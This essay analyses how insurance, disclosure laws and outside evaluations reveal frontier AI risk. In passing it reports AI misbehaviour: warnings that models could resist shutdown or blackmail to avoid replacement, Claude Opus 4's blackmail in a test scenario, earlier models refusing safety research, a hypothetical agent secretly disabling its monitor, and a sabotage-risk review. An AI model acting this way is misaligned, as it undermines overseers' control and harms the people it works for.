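In the prospectus that contains these figures, Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, would have "sufficient capacity or expertise" to provide cover on that scale, according to a passage quoted in National Law Review. The company adds that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

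Insurers lack capacity when the possible loss is too large for their capital, and they lack expertise when they don't know how to price it. The passage mentions both problems without indicating which matters more, and it gives no limit, premium or probability. It usefully warns shareholders that they would bear most of a very large loss. But any frontier developer could truthfully have written the same about itself, so the passage doesn't help shareholders judge whether Anthropic's models are more dangerous than anyone else's.

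Developers also buy specialised policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, Hindustan Times reports, because a policy shows that somebody else has examined the risk and accepted some of it. How much reassurance a policy should give depends on its price and limit. A $50 million policy sold for $2.5 million a year would show that the insurer thought the chance of a full payout in a given year was below 5 percent. The insurer could still believe that any event causing a full payout would probably be a catastrophe.

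An AI insurance policy may not cover dangerous capabilities. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older kinds of policy and exclusions. It finds that insurers are sorting AI risk by type of loss. Munich Re, for example, emphasises model performance and drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes after its training). Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's of London market emphasise hallucination (a model's false statements) and general AI liability, while Coalition emphasises deepfakes. A safety evaluation showing that a model could help terrorists make a virus might not affect the price of cover for drift.

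Three people coded each of the study's 1,430 combinations of threat and product, based on what insurers say in public. If a product page mentioned hallucination, they counted it as covered, even though the contract might not cover it. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. The study is therefore a better guide to what insurers want to sell than to which claims they would pay.

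Insurers that want to price dangerous capabilities may not be able to test them. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports on this problem. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues there that if independent evaluators cannot test such models, insurers will end up pricing uncertainty instead of risk, which usually means higher premiums, narrower cover or both.

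Insurers can still learn something when a developer restricts access to a model. The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, on the same tests of offensive cyber skills. An insurer could have learned a fair amount about what such models can do by testing GPT-5.5, but not how well Anthropic's own safeguards worked.

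Access would not be enough without better tests. Pocock told Reinsurance News that insurers care about how models fail, how often, and whether many customers' models could fail together, none of which ordinary benchmarks measure. Some benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. Gallagher Re notes that Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98 percent on a standard programming test. It also reports that running a broad set of capability tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which any insurer could afford. It is more expensive to find out how a model behaves in the situations that lead to claims.

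### What an exclusion reveals

Insurers have been quickly adding AI exclusions to ordinary business policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an online insurance marketplace, searched state records up to the end of July 2026 and found 4,078 records of such exclusions, 2,369 of them already in force. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies, but Rosanes gives it as the number in force across several kinds of policy.

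The count may overstate how widespread insurers' alarm is. These are state-level records, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states can presumably account for 40 of them. Some insurers also make no decision about AI. A spokesman for the insurer AIG told Hindustan Times that it adopts the standard forms automatically, as many insurers do, and that the forms only give it the option of excluding AI. But the count also leaves out insurers that do not have to file, which makes it too low in that respect. According to Bloomberg Law, policyholders should also worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, which insurers could apply to AI claims.

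Of the 4,078 exclusions, 3,955 are in types of policy that contractors and small businesses buy. The broadest form excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims arising out of generative AI, so a builder who used a chatbot for one estimate might lose cover for a later claim on that job. Insurers can have good reasons to worry about such claims whether or not frontier models could cause a catastrophe.

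Developers and the businesses that use their models also face different liabilities. Courts and contracts usually put the liability on the business that uses an AI system, according to *Gallagher Re*, and developers often cap what they owe their customers. However, Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses without limit). Even so, an exclusion in a customer's policy is generally weak evidence about the developer.

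Even an exclusion in a developer's own policy could have several causes. The insurer may think the risk is high, but insurers usually charge a high premium for a high risk they understand, as they do for young drivers. They tend to refuse cover when claims are close to certain or when nobody would pay the necessary premium. This may be why they exclude PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that have already led to multibillion-dollar settlements. Insurers filed 554 PFAS exclusions in the first few months of 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

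Insurers also exclude AI risks because they know too little about them. When Verisk announced its AI forms, there were at least 11 major US lawsuits over generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Those lawsuits are enough to worry an insurer but far too few to estimate a price from. An insurer that thinks the yearly chance of a claim could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent may find it simpler to exclude the risk than to argue with customers about it.

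Insurers may also exclude a risk because many customers could suffer it at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with $1 million of cover and a 1 percent chance of a claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the customers' losses are independent, it will almost never receive more than 25 claims, so it can hold $25 million to pay them. If all the customers use the same AI model and it fails for everyone or for no one, the insurer still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it must hold $1 billion. If holding capital costs 8 percent a year, the insurer must charge $12 million in total in the first case and $90 million in the second. The premium is seven and a half times as high even though each customer's chance of a loss is the same.

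Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only really new obstacle to insuring AI. It probably explains part of the rush to exclude AI from ordinary policies, where a single insurer may have thousands of customers using the same model. An exclusion can therefore be a response to a model's wide use as much as to its danger.

Outsiders can learn more from what insurers offer in place of the excluded cover. An insurer that sells the cover back at a very high price probably thinks the risk is high. One that restores it for customers who agree to extra testing probably lacked information. One that caps its total payout across all users of the same model is worried about correlated losses. So far there are few such offers to observe. Trades Coverage found no standard product that gives contractors back the AI cover they have lost, whereas separate cyber policies were already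 on sale when insurers excluded cyber risk from general policies.

Most existing AI cover is no easier to interpret. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers now bear is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Customers presumably pay something for this cover, but the amount is not separated from the rest of the premium, which also covers slips, fires and traffic accidents. An exclusion at least shows that the insurer is no longer covering the risk unintentionally. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who sees a "major shift" in how insurers treat AI. This shift is good evidence that insurers have noticed the risk, but it doesn't show that they have measured it.

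### Would compulsory insurance produce better information?

Some legal scholars want the law to make insurers take on more AI risk. Gabriel Weil has proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance and having courts award extra damages when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. For example, if a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a much smaller accident of the same kind, the expected damage from the catastrophe would be $100 million. A court would have to award $10 billion in extra damages for the smaller accident to make the developer bear that expected cost.

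If policies covered such awards, insurers would have a reason to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which they lack under ordinary policy limits. But a $10 billion award is 200 times the limit that Munich Re offers, so most of the incentive would fall on the developer unless insurers greatly expanded their cover. The court would also have to explain its own estimate in public, though only after an accident.

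Cristian Trout, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring a few major developers to buy cover only for catastrophes, from a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own. He thinks insurance does the most good for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because the market does little to discourage them. He expects less benefit from a broad requirement to insure everyday AI risks.

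By contrast, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in a 2025 paper on the lessons of cybersecurity, doubt that insurers can price AI risk well or make developers much safer, because cyber insurers have struggled to do either. Insurance can even reduce the information available. In earlier work with Daniel Woods, they reported that after a security breach, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, in case people suing the company obtain the report. The company's insurer then lacks evidence it could have used to set prices or recommend precautions. Trout acknowledges that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging policyholders to hide information.

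The same problem could arise in AI. According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a member of the White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could in some cases refuse to pay a directors' and officers' claim if somebody had already reported the safety issue internally. He meant this to give a voluntary safety agreement more force. But it might also make executives prefer not to receive such reports, just as a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing.

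Trout responds to doubts about pricing partly by arguing that even a crude premium can restrain developers. He distinguishes how much of a risky activity a firm does from how carefully it does it, and considers care harder for insurers to assess. For example, an insurer that cannot tell safe models from dangerous ones might charge $50 million for every new frontier model. A developer that expected to earn only $40 million from a model would then not release it, so there would be fewer risky releases.

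This is a reasonable defence of insurance as a brake, but such a premium would not show outsiders which models are dangerous. A careful developer pays as much as a careless one, so better safeguards do not lower the premium. To charge careful developers less, the insurer would have to inspect and test the models, and Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence from cyber insurance suggests that this will be difficult. Trout can fairly reply that an insurer with five customers and billions of dollars at stake would try harder than one with thousands of small policies.

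Trout now works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, co-founded the company, which has backing from the Lloyd's market. According to the paper, the company did not fund the research. Trout's arguments do not depend on where he works, but his job is worth disclosing because an insurance requirement would probably benefit AI insurers.

### Who would see what a new insurer learned

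A mutual owned by the developers could learn a great deal, because its members would pay for each other's accidents and so would each want it to inspect the others closely. They would also have the expertise to understand the results. If a mutual of five developers needed $500 million a year and thought one member twice as risky as each of the rest, it would charge that member $167 million and the others $83 million each. These shares would show relative risk even if nobody outside knew how much of the total was load rather than expected losses, unless the mutual based them on revenue.

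But the public would see the shares only if the law required the mutual to publish them. After Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects and rates their plants, and the mutual that insures the plants against damage has used these ratings in setting premiums. The operators and their insurer seem to have benefited from the inspections, but the ratings are confidential, so people who live near the plants cannot look them up. With a single mutual, outsiders would also have no competing quotes to compare. Trout would at least rule out pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover. A developer that insured itself this way could choose its own premium, so outsiders could learn nothing from the price.

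AI catastrophe bonds would be more public and could solve the problem of the policy limit. One bond could default if AI causes $1 billion of damage within three years, and two others could have thresholds of $10 billion and $100 billion. If the spreads were 6, 3 and 1.5 percent and investors demanded three times the expected loss on each, their estimates of the yearly chances of reaching each threshold would be 2, 1 and 0.5 percent. These estimates could not be derived from a $50 million liability policy, because its payout is the same however far the damage exceeds the limit. The bonds would also be easier to interpret than a developer's shares, because a dangerous capability that made the developer richer would not raise the bonds' value.

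Investors would probably demand a larger multiple of the expected loss on bonds covering the worst disasters, because those disasters would hurt their other holdings too. If they wanted six times the expected loss on the $100 billion bond, its spread would imply a chance of 0.25 percent instead of 0.5. For hurricanes, outsiders can use the modelled loss to tell a higher multiple from a higher chance of disaster, but a modelled loss for AI would be little more than a guess. Investors might also do little research. Learning that the yearly chance of default is 1 percent rather than 3 percent is worth about $2 million a year to someone who owns an entire $100 million bond issue, barely more than the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. And because the bonds would cover damage from any AI model, they would not show whose model was dangerous. Professional investors would see the full documents,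 while the public would mostly rely on the trade press for the spreads.

A public backstop might produce the least information, because the government would take over the losses whose price outsiders most want to know. Some industry officials have asked for one, according to Hindustan Times. The US government has shared insurers' largest terrorism losses since 2002 without charging an upfront premium, so that layer of risk has no price. Since 2015, however, the law has required the Treasury to collect data from insurers on their terrorism cover, and the Treasury publishes summaries. Congress could attach a similar condition to an AI backstop and require insurers to report their premiums, limits and test results for each developer. Officials would then see the details, and the public would see whatever the law required officials to publish.

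## Published records: what disclosure rules have brought out

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a summary of each new model's catastrophic risks when they release it. New York will apply nearly the same rule from January 1, 2027. The European Union relies less on publication. It requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models, and developers that sign its code of practice also agree to send a regulator a detailed report, which may never become public.

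California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote to resemble California's law in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties, and a Code of Practice published by the European Commission (2025) sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will assume that companies following it comply with the Act.

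| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties apply only above $500 million of yearly revenue | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Duty to test | Only what the developer's own safety framework promises | Same | Yes |
| Duty to publish | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Same | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
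| Duty to report in confidence | Summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Full report on each model by its release |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Same | Public summary: safeguards and commercial secrets. Regulator's copy: only what national security law requires |
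| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and the EU's AI Office. The European rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

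California's maximum fine is about half the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial, whereas the AI Act would allow a fine of $1.5 billion for a developer with $50 billion of revenue. A developer that breaks the Californian law could also lose customers or face lawsuits from investors, so being caught could cost it more than the fine.

Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. Neither counts a fall in share value as property damage, so a safety scandal that cut a developer's market value by $100 billion but harmed nobody else would not be a catastrophe under either law, though it would matter a great deal to investors.

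### Testing, publishing and reporting in confidence

Neither state requires any particular safety test. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. This gives developers a legal reason to keep their promises vague. A developer that promises a laboratory trial before every release breaks the law if it skips one, but if it promises only to assess biological risks "as appropriate", a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation.

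Earlier versions of California's SB 53 would have required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and one would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, according to the bill's history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law contains neither requirement. New York also dropped audits, along with whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

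California and New York have very similar requirements for frameworks and public reports. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls them identical in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, but only New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. New York's new office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, under rulemaking authority that Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as broad. New York's rules could therefore become considerably stricter without another vote in the legislature.

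The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. Signatories to the code of practice promise to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also promise to run lighter evaluations during development, at points chosen in advance, such as when training has used a certain amount of computing power.

Signatories then give the AI Office a Model Report, which must explain why the developer considers the model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. The report also includes every evaluation result relevant to the risks, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and a description of how the developer's models may change over the next six months. An insurer writing a one-year policy would find this information very useful.

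The AI Office also gets at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. This makes selective reporting harder, but five samples can easily miss infrequent behavior. If a model cheated in 10 percent of runs, five samples would have a 41 percent chance of including a case. If it cheated in 1 percent of runs, the chance would be only about 5 percent, and the office would need about 300 samples to raise it to 95 percent. The developer draws the samples, so the office has to trust that they are random.

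The public gets much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from it. They need not publish a summary for a model that meets the code's conditions for being at least as safe as an earlier model whose risks they have already assessed. Of the four rules compared earlier, the EU's approach is closest to testing and reporting in confidence, except that developers remain free to publish good results.

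Confidential reports might still help some outsiders indirectly. An insurer knows every signatory with a covered model on the European market must have a Model Report, so it can ask to see it before quoting a premium. A developer that refuses cannot claim it never ran the evaluations, and the insurer can reasonably treat the refusal as a bad sign.

Under California's SB 53, the public also learns little about models that a developer uses only internally. A developer must publish its report when outsiders get access to a model, and until then the state receives only confidential summaries. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, the model was still unreleased, so the law did not require the announcement.

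The number of companies covered is also uncertain in Europe. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If they do, the AI Office would receive many reports on models far behind the frontier and might have less time to read the important ones.

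### What developers actually publish

The best-known measure of openness, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, suggests that reporting has worsened since 2024. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about how they build their main models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers most often withheld information about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

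Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new indicators and covered several companies for the first time, so the average could have fallen even if no developer had become more secretive. The index also measures openness in general, so a developer could score well by describing its training data and energy use while revealing little about whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

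Safety frameworks are more relevant, because both state laws depend on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each developer on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

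A developer that copied the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Each of these stronger commitments had already been made by at least one developer, so the low scores cannot all be due to unrealistic criteria. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was largest for governance, at 75 percent versus 20 percent. For risk analysis, the figures were 39 and 17 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risks do not yet exist.

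The frameworks were consistently weak in three areas. Most developers made almost no commitment to look for kinds of danger they had not already listed. All scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Plans for keeping control of a misbehaving model mostly described future research. An investor or insurer who read all 12 frameworks would therefore find few numbers to use in a calculation.

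Independent oversight was also scarce. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 scores for involving internal auditors were also zero. Many developers said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Some measured their risks relative to competitors, so each could still claim to be no worse than the rest if every developer lowered its standards.

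These scores are good evidence about the documents but weaker evidence about the companies' behaviour. A developer might take precautions that it never wrote down, or ignore the ones it did. The scoring also required judgement. The benchmark comes largely from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which shares three authors with the assessment, and someone who disagreed with that proposal might rank the developers differently.

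Some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear justification. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer can still weaken its promises, but outsiders will know when it has done so and can judge its reasons. Both studies date from before SB 53 took effect, so neither can show whether the law has improved what developers publish.

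### Ninety-three pages of possible harms

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 is a much longer disclosure than any of these laws requires. Its risk factors section, which lists what could harm the investment, fills 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, a competitor in AI, had 38 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 250 pages, according to an Associated Press article in Mint. Risk factors took up about 28 percent of Anthropic's filing and at most about 15 percent of SpaceX's.

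Some of the risks Anthropic disclosed could appear in almost any technology company's prospectus, such as losing key staff, depending on a few large customers, or failing to obtain enough computing power. Others are specific to AI. The company warned that its models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to avoid replacement, CBS News reports, and that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

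The filing warns that new models could arrive too fast to evaluate, which matters to anyone who relies on safety evaluations because the warning comes from the company that runs them. But the warning covers only what might happen. It does not disclose which evaluations, if any, Anthropic has already failed to finish, how often this has happened, or whether the company released a model anyway.

US securities law encourages companies to list possible harms. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company if the registration statement left out an important fact it had to include. They do not have to prove the company meant to mislead them. Suppose an extra paragraph costs $10,000 in lawyers' time, and leaving it out creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $500 million judgment. The omission has an expected cost of $50,000, so the company should include the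 paragraph even if the harm is very unlikely. The main drawback is that investors have more to read, which barely affects the company.

Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. A particular warning is therefore poor evidence that a company has the problem it describes. Suppose 10 percent of developers have a serious safety problem, and that 95 percent of those developers and 90 percent of the others include a warning about it. A warning would then raise the estimated chance of a problem only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent.

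The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies to discuss the important factors that make an investment risky, but not to give a probability for each. A company has good reasons not to volunteer one. If it put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and something went wrong, shareholders' lawyers would ask how it arrived at that figure and who inside the company had disagreed. Competitors would probably offer no figure, so an honest estimate could also make the company look uniquely dangerous.

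A company can leave test results out of its prospectus for similar reasons, even when it has published them elsewhere. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs of one contrived scenario. A risk factor can mention blackmail without giving such a figure. An investor would learn more about a model's dangers from the safety report Anthropic published with it than from the prospectus.

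Risk factors can still be informative. In a 2014 study of US companies, John Campbell and colleagues found that firms facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that share prices reflected what they disclosed. Anthropic's longer list could therefore partly reflect greater danger, but page count alone can't rule out other explanations, such as more cautious lawyers or a company that has always talked openly about catastrophe and tries to attract customers by doing so.

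The law also limits a company's ability to describe a harm as hypothetical when it knows the harm has already happened. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that investors could sue Facebook over a warning that people might misuse users' data, because the company allegedly knew that this had already happened. If Anthropic knew that a model had caused serious harm, describing such harm as only possible would be legally dangerous. This gives investors some protection against concealed incidents, but little help in estimating the chance of future ones.

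### How late the public can learn of an incident

Incident reports could give outsiders more direct evidence than lists of possible harms, but both state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, defined as one involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

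Suppose a developer's AI agents break into a hospital's computers and copy patient records, but nobody is hurt and the agents do not deceive the developer. Neither state would require a report. Under the EU's code, the developer would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

Now suppose the agents also secretly disabled the software that monitored them, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in happens on January 10, 2027, and the developer discovers everything on March 1. If all three sets of rules apply, these are the latest dates on which officials and the public would learn of it:

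| Rule | Deadline for telling officials | Days since the break-in | What the public must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | March 4 | 53 | Anonymised totals in an annual report from January 2028 |
| EU code | March 6 | 55 | Nothing specific |
| California | March 16 | 65 | Anonymised totals in the next annual report, due in January 2028 |

Officials learn of the break-in late mostly because the developer did not notice it for 50 days. A shorter reporting deadline would not reduce that time, so California would save only 12 days by adopting New York's 72-hour rule.

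The public would have to wait almost a year after the break-in for the annual reports, which would not identify the developer. An investor might learn that five incidents had occurred across the industry without knowing whether to sell shares in Anthropic, Google or neither. Both states also exempt the original reports from public-records requests. California's legislators argued that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a strong reason for secrecy while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but it hardly justifies permanently withholding the developer's name once the weakness is fixed.

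California law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents from punishment if they report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not extend the same protection to an employee who tells a journalist, so it does not directly help the public learn about these dangers.

The public might learn of the break-in sooner if the hospital announced it, a patient found stolen records online, or the developer disclosed it early because it thought waiting would look worse. Securities law can also require disclosure sooner than the AI laws do. Listed US companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident affecting their own systems within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. If thieves stole a listed developer's model weights, shareholders might hear of it within days, even though the theft would not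 be a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless somebody was injured.

The EU's code produces the most detailed incident records. The first report must cover what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer has done about it. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report explaining the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The Commission published a standard form in November 2025 to make reports more consistent, according to MLex (2025). A regulator could use such records to learn which failures recur. Insurers would value the same information because they have so few claims to learn from, but the code does not entitle them to see it.

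### The case for publication, and three objections

California's legislators drew on the argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) for SB 53. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and argue that more transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust. They say it would let customers compare developers and let lawmakers base future rules on evidence. They also recommend collecting reports of harm after release, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every failure.

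The report summarises its approach as "trust but verify", but SB 53, the law that followed, relies much more on trust than on verification. Bommasani and colleagues wanted independent ways to check developers' claims. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to involve any. An analysis for the California Legislature called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and said it was much narrower than SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

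The largest developers can afford the paperwork that mandatory publication requires. If preparing the reports took 20 people at $500,000 each, the yearly cost of $10 million would be 2 percent of revenue for a company just above California's threshold and 0.02 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. Developers can also include the required information in the safety reports they already publish with new models. A more serious objection is that details might help competitors or attackers. Both states therefore allow redactions, but the developer must normally describe and justify what it removed, so readers know that something is missing.

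Critics can also argue that companies will comply with disclosure rules without changing their behavior. SB 53 is vulnerable to this criticism, especially in its rules for developers with revenue below $500 million. Their public reports need only cover items such as a website address, contact details, the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so they could comply without publishing anything about safety. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and judged it "foundational but limited", finding that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely.

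Supporters can reply that a weak public document is still useful if somebody reads it. Stelling and colleagues could compare 12 developers only because all 12 had published frameworks, and each company can use the scores to see which stronger promises its competitors have made. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Brookings says California is starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. That is a reasonable start if legislators return to the subject when they have the evidence.

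Selective reporting is a harder problem. Under SB 53, developers choose which assessments to run, subject to their own frameworks, and write the summaries themselves. Suppose a developer runs ten versions of a cyberattack test, and its safeguards hold in eight. It could truthfully write that safeguards "held in most scenarios", even though an insurer might need to know about the two failures. The ban on misleading statements would prevent an outright lie but probably not every flattering summary, particularly when outsiders do not know the ten tests exist.

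If developers had to publish a list of every evaluation, with the number of runs and the result of each, omissions would be much easier to spot. Developers could still redact details that might help an attacker, as long as they showed whether the model had passed. Like other disclosure rules, this requirement could discourage voluntary testing in California. That risk would be lower in the EU, where developers have to evaluate their models anyway and signatories already give the AI Office most of the necessary information.

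## Confidential examination: what regulators and outside evaluators see

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in September 2025. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of how little time outside evaluators get. Most investors and insurers get even less time with an unreleased model.

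What evaluators can learn also depends on how much of the model they can see. With "black-box" access, they can only send it requests and read its replies. With "grey-box" access, they can also see some of its internal numbers, such as the probabilities it gave to different words. With "white-box" access, they can examine the whole model and retrain it. Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which makes them more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Wider access also increases how much a careless or dishonest evaluator could leak.

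### Who can look, and who can refuse

| Route | What the examiner sees | Can the developer refuse? | Who pays | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models, often before release | Yes | Taxpayers | Tests of many models, often within days |
| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Only by risking a fine | Presumably the EU | Enforceable since August 2026 |
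| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, staff and records | Yes | So far the evaluator, with free computing from the developer | Two short assessments in 2026 |
| Illinois audits | Evidence that the developer obeys the state's law | No | The developer | Due to start in 2028 |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | Yes | Presumably the developer | Six companies signed in September 2026 |

The UK institute cannot force a developer to hand over a model. It publishes some of its findings, such as its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Mythos, but others appear only in developers' documents. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the institute's tests.

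The European Commission has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine. The Act does not require the Commission to publish what it finds, so outsiders may not know when it has used these powers.

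An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access to non-public models and records. Nuclear and banking regulators have long placed inspectors inside the companies they supervise. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should host evaluators continuously, because their internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to give an outside team ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar commitment, but no law requires either company to follow through.

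Illinois' SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law, which requires it to publish a safety framework, among other things. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass the audit and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, which also calls for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The Associated Press reports that the accord is voluntary.

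### What examiners found in 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is an example of an examination based mainly on documents. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging work or acting on its own. Over three weeks in February and March, METR read the full version of Anthropic's report and asked more than two dozen questions.

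METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found parts of the argument weak. For example, Anthropic's evidence that the model could not soon replace a junior researcher came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. In the final results, none of them thought it could, but five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. Anthropic had published the original answers elsewhere, so METR found this problem through careful reading, not access to confidential material.

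METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An insurer or regulator judging an unreleased model would not have that evidence.

Anthropic cut five passages from the public version of its report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would have told the public little more about the risk. Anthropic also revised the report in response to METR's criticisms, which led METR to withdraw two significant objections and six minor ones. As a result, the public got a better report, along with METR's review of it. But Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and readers have to trust METR where it dropped or softened an objection because of something Anthropic told it privately.

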